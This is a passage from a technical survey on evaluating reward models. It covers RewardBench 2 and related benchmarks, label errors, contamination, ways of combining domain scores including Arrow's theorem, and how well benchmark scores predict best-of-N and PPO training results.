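A reward model may favour text that resembles the output of the language model it was built from. Malik and colleagues gave reward models based on Tulu, Llama and Qwen the same 977 chat prompts, with responses from eight language models. They compared ranks because the reward models score on different scales. Reward models built on each base ranked responses from that base model, or a close relative, higher than the other reward models did. The effect was slight but statistically significant, and it remained when they compared reward models trained on the same data.

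This bias can distort a benchmark. For example, if most of the right responses come from Llama models, reward models built on Llama would have an advantage. RewardBench 2 reduces the problem by using responses from 20 models. Taking all the responses in an item from one model is a more direct solution, since the bias then affects right and wrong responses alike. It also resembles best-of-N sampling. However, the model then has to produce both good and bad responses to the same prompt, which rules out prompts that are very easy or very hard for it.

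### Finding wrong labels

Land and Bikel looked for wrong labels by checking whether stronger models agree with a label more often than weaker ones. They tested 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, including RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. For each item, they modelled the probability that a model of ability $\theta$ agrees with the label as

$$P(\text{agree}) = c + (d - c)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

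Here $b$ is the item's difficulty, $a$ is how sharply the item separates strong from weak models, $c$ is the agreement with the label expected from very weak models, and $d$ is the agreement expected from very strong ones. The curve was fitted twice, once with $d = 1$ and once with $d = 0$. If $d = 0$ fits better, agreement falls as ability rises, and the label is probably wrong.

This method flagged 874 items. According to reference labels from GPT-5.4, 81% of them were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the other items. Together, these figures imply that 6% to 7% of the analysed items have an unreliable label. However, the reference labels summarise other strong models' assessments, so they could share the method's main weakness, which is that a correct label looks wrong if strong models make the same mistake.

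Land and Bikel inspected flagged items by hand and found three recurring causes. Some items label a response as best because it follows the construction rule, even though another response is better. Others carry over uncorrected errors from an older dataset. In the rest, no single response is clearly best. In one item from an older chat benchmark, the response labeled best claims that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan.

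A good reward model should often disagree with labels that are wrong. Most did, agreeing with 38% of the detected errors, but Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B agreed with 78%. Land and Bikel suggest that its 40 million training pairs, which come from public sources, may include benchmark items, or that its developers may have tuned it to these benchmarks. The results don't show which explanation is right, but either would make its benchmark scores a poor guide to its accuracy on new prompts.

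### Contamination, tuning and saturation

Contamination, the presence of benchmark items or close copies in a model's training data, is easy to cause by accident. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists several overlaps that researchers found by searching for matching eight-word sequences, including those between WildChat and safety evaluations and between the NuminaMath dataset and MATH. The search misses near copies, such as a mathematics problem with different numbers. Lambert and colleagues warned that the original RewardBench could be contaminated because some developers train on the public chat benchmarks it takes prompts from.

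Reused prompts cause another problem for reward models. Suppose a benchmark takes its mathematics prompts from MATH, and its author validates it by checking whether high-scoring reward models select better answers on MATH. A reward model that has memorised MATH solutions will do well on both. The benchmark will then seem to predict downstream results even if its scores don't predict performance on new problems. Malik and colleagues wanted unpublished prompts mainly for this reason, although such prompts offer less protection once the benchmark is public.

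Developers can also tune to a benchmark without training on it, by repeatedly choosing the data or settings that score best. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) validated its training techniques on RewardBench, where its models ranked first and seventh in October 2024. Other developers then adopted its dataset, so any quirks that happened to help on RewardBench could spread. *Beyond Rubrics* separates development from testing more clearly. Excluding the Ties subset, it uses 500 RewardBench 2 items to develop a judging method and the remaining 1,263 to test it. This prevents memorisation, but both sets were built the same way, so the method can still learn quirks that don't occur in real use.

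Malik and colleagues report that leading models on RewardBench score at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2. Part of this drop comes from using four responses instead of two. Consider a reward model that passes 90% of items with two responses:

- If it recognises the right response on 80% of items and guesses on the rest, it would pass 85% of items with four responses (80% + 20%/4).
- If all comparisons are equally hard and the errors in its scores follow a bell curve, it would pass about 78%.

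The format could therefore account for 5 to 12 of the 20 points. Harder responses, new prompts and the loss of gains from tuning probably account for the rest.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. The original RewardBench is saturated. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) says it is close to saturation and favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences, but still uses it because it is popular. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* still reported RewardBench scores in November 2026. RM-Bench is nearly saturated too, with a top average of 96.0%.

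Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads the published RewardBench 2 ranking with an average score of 84.1. In June 2026, *Skill-RM* listed the same score for it and 82.3 for a system that combines Qwen3-32B with automatically written rubrics. The room left for improvement varies widely by domain. The Skywork model scores 66.3 on instruction following but 98.4 on Focus and 96.7 on safety, so new items would be most useful in Focus and safety, where little room is left.

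Wrong labels matter more as scores rise. If 5% of labels are wrong and each item has two responses, a perfect reward model scores 95%, while one that has learned the errors can score 100%. Near the top of a saturated benchmark, a higher score may therefore reflect learned labeling errors rather than better judgment.

### How common these faults are

Bean and colleagues' review of 445 language model benchmarks suggests that such faults are widespread. It found that 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks, 31.2% used data generated by language models, and 12.3% took their items only from datasets that were easy to obtain. In 78.2% of the articles, there was a definition of what the benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as is typical for qualities such as harmlessness. The review covers language model benchmarks in general, so the rates for reward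 model benchmarks may differ.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors precisely define the quality being measured, control for unrelated skills, and choose items that represent the whole task. Benchmark authors should also explain the limits of any reused data, prepare for contamination by keeping some items private, and use statistical tests to compare models. Finally, they should analyse the errors that models make and justify the claim that the benchmark is valid.

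RewardBench 2 follows several of these recommendations. It uses new prompts, checks for overlap and gives a reason for most design choices. But its published ranking has no error bars, and several domains lack a test for the confounds described above. Error analysis is perhaps the most useful recommendation for reward models, because it can reveal that a model reaches the right verdicts for the wrong reasons.

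### Checks for each domain

In every domain, the author should score two simple baselines, one that always picks the longest response and one that always picks the shortest. Reviewers who can't see the labels should relabel a random sample of items, and a paraphrased copy of some items should give a similar ranking of reward models. Each domain also needs its own checks:

- **Chat:** Compare responses in the same style, and report the effect of style separately.
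- **Factuality:** Include natural errors, and have people check some items on which the judges agreed as well as some that the author discarded.
- **Instruction following:** Take all the responses to a prompt from one model, and check by hand that the compliant response still answers the question.
- **Mathematics and code:** Verify the answer key or tests, and swap the answer format between right and wrong responses.
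- **Safety:** Publish the policy behind the labels, and include harmless requests so that a preference for refusing can't earn full marks.
- **Questions with several right answers:** List the acceptable answers in advance, and check that the reward model separates right from wrong more clearly than it separates one right answer from another.

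## Combining many domains into one judgment

A benchmark with six domains gives each reward model six scores, but a developer usually has to choose one model. Most benchmarks therefore also publish an overall score, and the formula for it can determine which model ranks first.

### What an unweighted average assumes

In RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues calculate the total as the plain average of the six domain scores. This is easy to understand, and nobody can accuse the benchmark's authors of choosing weights to suit a favourite. But a plain average makes several assumptions:

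- **Every domain matters equally.** Ties makes up a sixth of the total, though few developers expect a sixth of their prompts to have several equally good short answers.
- **A point is worth the same in every domain.** Across the 21 models in the published table, scores have a standard deviation of 8.0 points in instruction following but only 2.5 in safety. Equal weights therefore give instruction following about three times as much influence on the ranking.
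- **Strength makes up for weakness.** A reward model can lose 10 points on safety and win them back on mathematics.
- **The list of domains is right.** Splitting mathematics into algebra and geometry would double its weight, even if nobody thought it should count double.

In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) ask whether a high score on one task can compensate for a low score on another. For safety it often can't, because good judgment in mathematics doesn't make a harmful answer less harmful.

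### Other rules and their effect on RewardBench 2

A developer who knows how the reward model will be used can weight each domain by how often its prompts come up and how much harm a mistake does. Suppose 80% of the accounting software company's requests are for support and 20% are for code. Reward model A scores 80% on support and 70% on coding, while B scores 76% and 82%. B has the higher unweighted average (79% to 75%), but A leads by 78.0% to 77.2% when the scores are weighted by number of requests. If a bad script does three times as much damage as a bad support answer, accounting for both frequency and damage changes the weights to 57% for support and 43% for code, and B leads by 78.6% to 75.7%.

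A cautious developer might instead judge each model by its lowest domain score, or by a low quantile of its domain scores, meaning a value near the bottom of their range. Rank voting ranks the models within each domain, then combines the rankings. A tester can also publish the domain scores as a profile, without a total.

The table applies some of these rules to five models from the published RewardBench 2 results. The Skywork model is Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and LMUnit is LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, a language model judge from Contextual AI. For the domain where each model does worst relative to the others, the last row shows how many standard deviations its score is above or below the average of all 21 models.

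| Rule | Skywork | LMUnit | PGRM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 80.0 | 79.5 | 77.7 |
| Half the weight on mathematics | 81.5 | 78.3 | 77.6 | 83.6 | 80.7 |
| Worst domain | 66.3 | 54.4 | 50.6 | 61.9 | 57.5 |
| Worst domain, rescaled | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.2 | −2.6 | −1.8 |

Skywork leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 4.6 points on the plain average. With half the weight on mathematics and a tenth on each of the other five domains, Gemini leads by 2.1 points. If those five keep equal weights, Gemini overtakes Skywork when mathematics has about 40% of the total weight.

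LMUnit ranks second on the plain average but falls behind both Gemini models when ranked by lowest domain score. This is weak evidence against LMUnit. Instruction following is the lowest-scoring domain for all 21 models, so the second ranking uses only that domain's 160 items and leaves out the other 1,705. LMUnit trails Gemini 2.5 Flash by only five items.

Rescaling the scores to correct for each domain's difficulty nearly reverses the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro now comes last of the five because it scores 80.5 on Focus, where the average is 92.7. Of the 21 models, only Skywork and PGRM are above average in every domain. A developer who wants a model with no weak domains needs to decide whether "weak" means below an acceptable level or worse than the competition. In the first case, setting a separate minimum for each domain is better than comparing raw scores across domains.

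### Does the weakest domain predict training results?

Frick and colleagues found some evidence that it does. They trained a policy on each of nine reward models and had people vote on the policies' answers. They also measured each reward model's accuracy on six categories of human votes, including easy prompts, hard prompts, coding and mathematics. They rescaled the scores in each category to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then summarised each model's six scores with quantiles ranging from the lowest score to the highest.

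For nearly every metric Frick and colleagues tried, lower quantiles predicted people's preferences among the trained policies better than higher quantiles did. For accuracy, the correlation peaked at 0.80 at low quantiles. They suggest that a reward model has to be robust on every kind of input because the policy can exploit a weakness in any domain during training.

This explanation makes more sense for PPO than for DPO, which they used, because DPO's fixed pairs give the policy less opportunity to find the reward model's weaknesses. A simpler explanation is that a reward model that judges code badly mislabels many coding pairs, and voters notice the resulting bad code. But this doesn't explain why a weak category would hurt more than a strong one helps.

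The statistical evidence is also limited. With nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.80 runs from about 0.29 to 0.96. The paper's conclusion gives an overall correlation of 0.77 between PPE and downstream performance, so the gain from using low quantiles may be small. Frick and colleagues also tried several metrics and many quantiles, and the best of many results tends to look better than it would on new reward models.

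Noise causes a further problem for any rule based on the minimum. Suppose reward model A has a true accuracy of 75% in all six domains, while B has 72% in one domain and 80% in the others. If each measured score has a standard error of 3 points, A's lowest score will average about 71.2, because any of its six domains can score low by chance, and B's will average about 71.8. The rule will therefore tend to favour B, even though B's true accuracy in its worst domain is 3 points lower than A's.

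A low score in one domain is a good reason to test a reward model further in that domain, but ranking models by their lowest domain score is a poor method unless every domain has many items.

### Rank voting and Arrow's theorem

Rank voting uses only the order of the models in each domain, so it avoids the question of whether a point in safety is worth a point in mathematics. But it also ignores the size of the gaps between models. Skywork beats Gemini 2.5 Pro in five of the six RewardBench 2 domains, but in one of them, Ties, it leads by only 81.2 to 81.1. That lead counts as much as Gemini's 12.2-point lead in mathematics.

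Many voting rules can combine the rankings from each domain into one. Plurality counts the domains in which a model ranks first. The Borda rule gives a model, in each domain, one point for every rival it beats there. The Copeland rule takes the number of rivals a model beats in a majority of domains and subtracts the number that beat it in a majority.

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every such rule has a flaw. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply his theorem to benchmarks, with tasks as the voters and models as the candidates. If there are at least three tasks and three models, no rule for turning task rankings into an overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

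- It works for every possible combination of task rankings.
- If every task ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the tasks order A and B, and not on where they place other models.
- No single task always decides the result.

An example from Zhang and Hardt has nine tasks, which first rank three models and then rank a fourth model, D, as well:

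| Number of tasks | Original ranking | Ranking with D |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

In the original rankings, A beats B on six tasks, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five. A majority vote on each pair therefore produces a cycle with no winner. The Borda rule avoids the cycle by adding up all the wins, which gives A and B 10 each and C 7. But once D enters, B has 19 wins and A has 16, although the order of A and B is unchanged on every task. B gains more because it beats D on all nine tasks, while A beats D on only six. On a leaderboard that uses this rule, a developer could raise a model's rank by also submitting a weaker version of it.

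The same thing can happen with real reward models. Among the top five in RewardBench 2, LMUnit-llama3.1-70b has a slightly better average rank than PGRM. Adding Gemini 2.5 Flash to the comparison reverses their order, and the reversal depends on a single safety item.

Rofin and colleagues measured how often this happens on GLUE, a language understanding benchmark, by adding 30 systems to a leaderboard in random order. New systems changed the order of those already ranked about 8 times per run under the Borda rule and 2.8 times under the Copeland rule. However, the Copeland rule left six systems tied.

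A plain average never has this problem because each model's average depends only on its own scores. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply because an average uses the size of the gaps between scores, not just their order. But averaging assumes that gaps in different domains are comparable. Rescaling the scores by their mean and standard deviation brings the problem back, because adding a model changes both.

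#### Diversity against stability

Zhang and Hardt also measured whether benchmarks with more varied tasks have less stable rankings. They define the diversity of a benchmark with $n$ tasks and $m$ models as

$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}{n^2(m^3 - m)}$$

where $R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks across the tasks and $\bar{R}$ is the average of these sums. Diversity is 0 if every task ranks the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings are unrelated. For the top five models in RewardBench 2, it is about 0.78, while random rankings by six domains would average 0.83. These five models differ mainly in what they are good at, so their order in the total depends heavily on the weights.

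To measure instability, Zhang and Hardt looked for changes that preserve the order of models within every task but disturb the overall ranking as much as possible. For rankings based on votes, they added models. For averages, they randomized some of a task's labels, which shrinks the gaps between models without changing their expected order on that task.

Random labels in one domain can change which model has the higher average. If a third of the Focus labels in RewardBench 2 were random, every model's Focus score would move a third of the way towards 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is 0.5 points behind PGRM on the published average, would then be 0.2 points ahead.

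Across seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine ranks, more diversity came with less stability. No benchmark did better than a linear trade-off between a benchmark with identical tasks and one with random rankings. Adding varied domains therefore tends to make the combined result less stable.

The result describes a worst case, since ordinary changes to a benchmark aren't designed to disturb its ranking. Random labels may also be a relevant change. A domain with many of them provides weaker evidence, so a tester might want it to count for less.

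#### When rankings are consistent

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to work for every possible combination of rankings, but real benchmarks may produce only some of them. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, identify conditions under which a majority vote on each pair of models always gives a consistent ranking. They mostly study metrics such as accuracy and speed as the voters, but the mathematics is the same for domains:

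- **Single-peaked rankings:** The tester can arrange the models in a line so that each domain has a favourite place on it and likes models less the further they are from it in either direction. The line might run from mathematics specialists to chat specialists.
- **Group-separable rankings:** Any set of three or more models splits into two groups, and every domain puts one group entirely above the other. The domains may disagree about which group is better.
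- **Nearly identical rankings:** Any two domains disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

The first two conditions guarantee a consistent ranking only when the number of voters is odd. Gordienko and colleagues tested all three on results from 57 exam subjects, using many small sets of models and metrics. In 46.5% of these combinations, at least one condition held for every subject. Majority votes gave a consistent ranking in 93.7% of individual cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings.

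The majority ranking was consistent more often when the metrics measured similar things. It was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, but in only 80.8% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Larger sets of models also satisfied the conditions less often, so these results may overstate consistency for a long leaderboard.

When a full ranking isn't possible, Gordienko and colleagues recommend looking for a model that beats every other model in a majority vote. If there isn't one, the tester reports the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine learning results. Majority votes gave a consistent ranking on 40 datasets and a single winner on another 21. On 18 of the remaining 19, the smallest group left out at least one model.

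In RewardBench 2, Skywork beats each of the other 20 models in at least four of the six domains, so it wins by this rule too. But a developer who mostly cares about mathematics should prefer Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### How often the leader changes with the weights

Sha and Zhao tested how much the top rank on the Open LLM Leaderboard depends on the weights given to its six benchmarks, using 10,000 random sets of weights. The model that leads with equal weights lost first place in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. The leader changed in 12% of draws when the weights were close to equal and in 63% when they were very uneven. The model that leads with equal weights ranked 441st of 4,576 in mathematics.

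Leaving out a benchmark can also change which model ranks first. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, which added almost nothing according to their redundancy measure, the overall ranking changed very little, but the top model fell to fourth. A total score can therefore reliably separate good models from bad ones without reliably identifying the best.

These results come from language models, and a leaderboard with thousands of entries has many near-ties at the top. We can do a similar calculation with RewardBench 2's published scores. If every set of weights is equally likely, LMUnit beats Skywork in about 20% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Skywork in about 10%, so Skywork would lose first place in roughly 30%. Most of these weightings don't match anyone's actual needs, so a developer who knows their weights should check only small changes to them.

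Sha and Zhao also prove a limit on how well one total can represent two domains. Suppose the domain scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$. Their sum has a variance of $2 + 2\rho$, so its correlation with either domain is

$$\frac{1 + \rho}{\sqrt{2 + 2\rho}} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + \rho}{2}}$$

When a total combines two domains, giving one more weight raises the total's correlation with that domain but lowers its correlation with the other. Equal weights therefore maximize the lower of the two correlations.

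Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between scores on MATH and on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, among 188 of the language models. A weighted total of these two scores, with positive weights, cannot have a correlation above 0.42 with both. The correlation across all the models on the leaderboard was about +0.5, which raises the limit to 0.87. The limit is 0.99 for BBH and MMLU-Pro, which rank the models almost identically, so a total of those two scores loses very little information.

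### Do preference and correctness measure the same thing?

Many benchmarks combine items about what people prefer with items about which answer is correct. If both kinds of item measure the same ability, improving a reward model on one kind should usually improve it on the other.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Length Scaling* with Mix-GRM, a family of generative reward models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in different ways before giving a verdict. The breadth version judges the responses by several criteria, such as clarity and tone. The depth version works out its own answer, then checks the responses against it. The mixed version learned breadth from preference data and depth from correctness data, and the baseline learned ordinary, unstructured reasoning.

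After this supervised training, the researchers trained each version further with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct verdicts. The table shows average accuracy on items from five reward model benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and PPE.

| Accuracy (%) | Preference, supervised | Correctness, supervised | Preference, after reinforcement learning | Correctness, after reinforcement learning |
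|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Breadth | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Depth | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Mixed | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

After supervised training, breadth improved preference accuracy and reduced correctness accuracy, while depth did the reverse. The overall scores, 69.8 for breadth and 69.4 for depth, barely show this difference.

But one reward model can do well on both preference and correctness. After reinforcement learning, the depth version beat the baseline on both, and the mixed version did better still. The two are therefore best treated as separate qualities.

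Preference may not be a single quality either. In the supervised stage, depth raised accuracy on RM-Bench's preference items from 63.3% to 70.6% but lowered it on RMB's from 80.5% to 70.1%. This may be because RM-Bench inserts mistakes into its wrong responses, so even its chat items partly test correctness. All these results come from one base model, and some of the differences are only a point or two.

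Zhang and colleagues also warn that specialised reasoning may be too rigid for tasks that require both abilities, such as writing a research report. Separate preference and correctness scores wouldn't show how well a reward model handles such tasks, so a benchmark for them needs items that test both together.

### When to publish no total

When the best reward models are good at different things and users need different things, a benchmark should publish a profile of domain scores without a total. It should also leave a domain out of any total if organisations disagree about the right labels, as they do for some safety items. If a domain is a strict requirement, the tester can set a minimum score for it and compare only the models that pass.

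A profile can still support firm conclusions. Skywork scores higher than nine of the other 20 models in every RewardBench 2 domain, so it ranks above all nine under any positive weights. For the remaining models, users can apply their own weights. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) presents an interface for the chatbot ranking LMArena that lets users choose and weight groups of prompts and see how the ranking changes. A small study suggests that this helps them think through what they need.

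*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that when test items are secret, publishing profiles gives developers more information that they can use, even unintentionally, to fit their models to the test. The number of items needed to prevent this in the worst case grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions if there is a small, fixed number of domains, but with the square root if there are many domains and the weights can be chosen freely. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten.

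Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language model benchmarks by submitting thousands of systems that randomly divided prompts between two models, then combining the systems that got good feedback. When the leaderboard released a profile for each submission that no earlier one beat on every score, the final system came first on the test items but not on new ones in 95% of trials. When it released only record totals, this happened in 49% of trials. They don't know how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

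Hiding the domain scores makes little sense for a benchmark with public items, because developers can calculate the scores themselves. A better precaution is to publish all the domain scores on the public items and keep a private set of items for occasional checks of the leading models.

Some users do need a total score, for instance to choose automatically among hundreds of training runs. They should fix the weights before seeing any results and report how much the weights would have to change for another model to rank first. But the accounting software company can do without a total. It selects one response per request, so it can use one reward model for coding and another for support, provided it can reliably tell the two kinds of request apart.

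## Testing scores against best-of-N and training results

Choosing a reward model by its benchmark score only makes sense if the score predicts the quality of the answers users will get. A validation study tests this by comparing several reward models' benchmark scores with their downstream results.

Most studies summarise the result as a Pearson correlation. If reward model $i$ has benchmark score $x_i$ and downstream result $y_i$, it is

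$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Pearson's correlation is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and −1 if they lie on a falling one. Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so only the order of the models counts. In both cases the sample size is the number of reward models, so a study of nine reward models has nine data points, however many test items or human votes were used to produce each one.

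### Designing the study

The reward models should be ones that somebody might actually choose between, without very weak ones that would inflate the correlation.

The policy should resemble the one the developer will use, and it has to make enough mistakes for the choice of reward model to matter, but these requirements can conflict.

Best-of-N is much cheaper to study than training, because every reward model can choose from the same responses. The accounting software company could sample eight responses to each of 300 requests and have people grade all 2,400 once. It could then calculate the best-of-8 result for any reward model, including ones released later, without any more grading. With PPO, each reward model needs its own training run, which produces new responses to grade.

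The downstream result should come from a source independent of both the benchmark and the reward models, such as human votes or automatic checks. A language model judge is cheaper, but if it shares a bias with some of the reward models, policies trained with those models will look better than they are.

For training, the tester also has to decide when to measure. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies on the verdicts of various language model judges. One policy, whose judge had been trained for the task, peaked at a rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460. Another, whose judge was an off-the-shelf version of the same model, had a lower peak but was rated 542 at that step. Which judge ranks higher therefore depends on whether the tester compares the policies at their peaks or at step 460.

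### PPE's training experiment

In 2024, PPE included the first large study with human voters. Frick and colleagues chose nine popular reward models that did well on the original RewardBench and used each to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO.

The researchers took 8,000 prompts, most of them from Chatbot Arena users, and sampled 16 responses to each from the untrained policy. Each reward model scored all 16. For each prompt, the researchers used the model's highest-scoring response as the chosen response and one from a randomly drawn position in its ranking as the rejected response. They used the same positions for every reward model, so the training sets differed only because of the rankings.

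Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes on the nine trained policies and three untrained Llama models over six days in September 2024.

| Reward model used for training | Accuracy on PPE's human votes (%) | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 1200 |
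| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 1172 |

The untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement. The differences are modest. Arena scores follow the Elo scale used in chess, so the best policy's 44-point lead over the worst means it would win about 56% of votes between the two.

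Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between PPE and downstream performance. The accuracies and Arena scores in the table give 0.71. Leaving out one reward model at a time gives correlations between 0.55 and 0.82, and leaving out both Athene models reduces the correlation to 0.28. PPE correctly ranks the two best reward models first, but it provides little evidence about the order of the other seven. Four of PPE's authors also worked on Athene, which is another reason to replicate the result with other reward models.

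How well a benchmark predicts training results also depends on the metric. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B has the lowest accuracy on individual votes of the nine reward models, but its ranking of the 20 chat models in PPE has a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking. The policy trained with it was no better than the original. Across the nine reward models, the ability to rank chat models had almost no correlation with the Arena scores. In a blog post on the same experiment, LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and rank correlation to choose a judge for comparing chat models.

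#### The negative correlation for RewardBench

Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena scores, but the comparison with PPE isn't quite fair to RewardBench. Frick and colleagues picked reward models that already had high RewardBench scores, which removed most of the variation in those scores that could have predicted the Arena scores. They did not pick the models by PPE score. They also decided which PPE metrics to emphasise after seeing the results for these nine models, whereas RewardBench's metric was fixed in advance.

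The result is still useful for choosing among the top models on RewardBench, since it suggests that a higher rank among them is no reason to expect a better policy. It doesn't show that RewardBench fails to separate good reward models from bad ones.

### How uncertain a correlation from nine models is

A standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a correlation is to convert it to a scale on which its errors roughly follow a bell curve:

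$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{SE}_z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For $r = 0.77$ and $n = 9$, $z$ is 1.02 with a standard error of 0.41, so its 95% interval is 0.22 to 1.82. Converting back to correlations gives an interval of 0.22 to 0.95. At the lower end, benchmark scores would explain about 5% of the variation in results, and at the upper end about 90%.

The interval narrows slowly as the number of reward models grows:

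| Number of reward models | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.77 |
|---|---|
| 6 | −0.11 to 0.97 |
| 9 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| 17 | 0.46 to 0.91 |
| 30 | 0.57 to 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.68 to 0.84 |

Collecting more votes would have helped PPE very little. Judging by the published margins of error, noise in the votes accounts for only about 8% of the variation between the nine Arena scores. A second training run for each reward model would have been more informative, because PPE trained only one policy per reward model and so can't show how much the scores vary between runs.

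### RewardBench 2 and best-of-N

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 on a much larger set of 113 reward models. They used each one for best-of-16 sampling on seven standard evaluations, with responses generated by Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly available model from the Allen Institute for AI.

The average RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result. If the 113 reward models were independent, the 95% interval would be 0.82 to 0.91. The true uncertainty is larger, because the set includes models that the researchers trained from a few base models and two collections of preference data, and such similar models are not separate tests of the benchmark.

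Among the six domains, factuality best predicted the average result. The mathematics domain predicted results well in both mathematics and code. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the fact that none of the seven downstream tasks directly tests either skill. The choice of tasks therefore partly determines which domains look valid. If the tasks had included a test of staying on topic, Focus might have been a much better predictor.

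#### Why they used a weak generator

Malik and colleagues also tried generating the responses with stronger models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. These models got so many answers right that it hardly mattered which response the reward model picked. Even the results on different downstream tasks stopped correlating with one another.

If a policy answers correctly 95% of the time, picking one of its answers at random already gives 95%, so a perfect reward model can add at most 5 points. If it answers correctly half the time, there are up to 50 points to gain. With 500 prompts, the standard error of a result near 95% is about 1 point, so noise would hide most differences between decent reward models.

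Choosing a weak generator was reasonable, but it makes the study less relevant to developers with strong policies. Their reward models have to find the rare wrong answer among many right ones, or tell a good answer from a slightly better one. A better design for them would use a strong policy and prompts hard enough that it fails about half the time.

### RewardBench 2 and PPO

For the training study, Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models. They always started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and took prompts from the Tulu models' training data. For each reward model, they report the average score on nine evaluations for the best checkpoint (saved version of the policy) they found across several training settings. The starting policy averages 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averages 60.3.

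The table gives each reward model's score on RewardBench 2, followed by the result of the policy it trained.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score → PPO result |
|---|---|
| Nine decent ones from the Tulu lineage, trained on matching prompts | 68.5 → 59.8, 68.0 → 60.4, 64.9 → 59.9, 60.0 → 59.5, 60.0 → 60.1, 59.9 → 59.6, 58.9 → 60.3, 55.5 → 60.7, 49.8 → 60.2 |
| Three deliberately bad ones from the same lineage | 41.4 → 56.4, 22.1 → 54.2, 6.1 → 38.0 |
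| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.6 → 54.5, 72.1 → 55.8, 69.5 → 56.4 |
| Two from the Tulu lineage, trained only on Skywork data | 67.1 → 57.0, 65.8 → 58.5 |

The nine decent reward models all led to nearly the same result, between 59.5 and 60.7, although their benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points. Two of the nine have the same listed base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs, yet their policies differ by 0.8 points. Most of the 1.2-point range could therefore be chance.

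#### The effect of lineage

The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores trained worse policies than all the others except the deliberately bad ones. The top scorer, at 72.6, improved the starting policy by just 0.4 points. All three were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy belongs to the Tulu lineage. Both lineages come from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, so different post-training was enough to cause the poor results.

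Some of the runs differ only in the reward model's base model. With the Tulu preference data, a reward model built on Llama Instruct gave a result of 56.4, while two built on Tulu 3 8B SFT with the same settings gave 59.5 and 60.3. With the combined Tulu and Skywork data, the results were 54.5 and 55.8 for Llama Instruct and 60.4 for Tulu. Using Llama Instruct lowered the result by 3 to 6 points, far more than the differences among the nine decent reward models. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues repeated the Llama runs with a smaller penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

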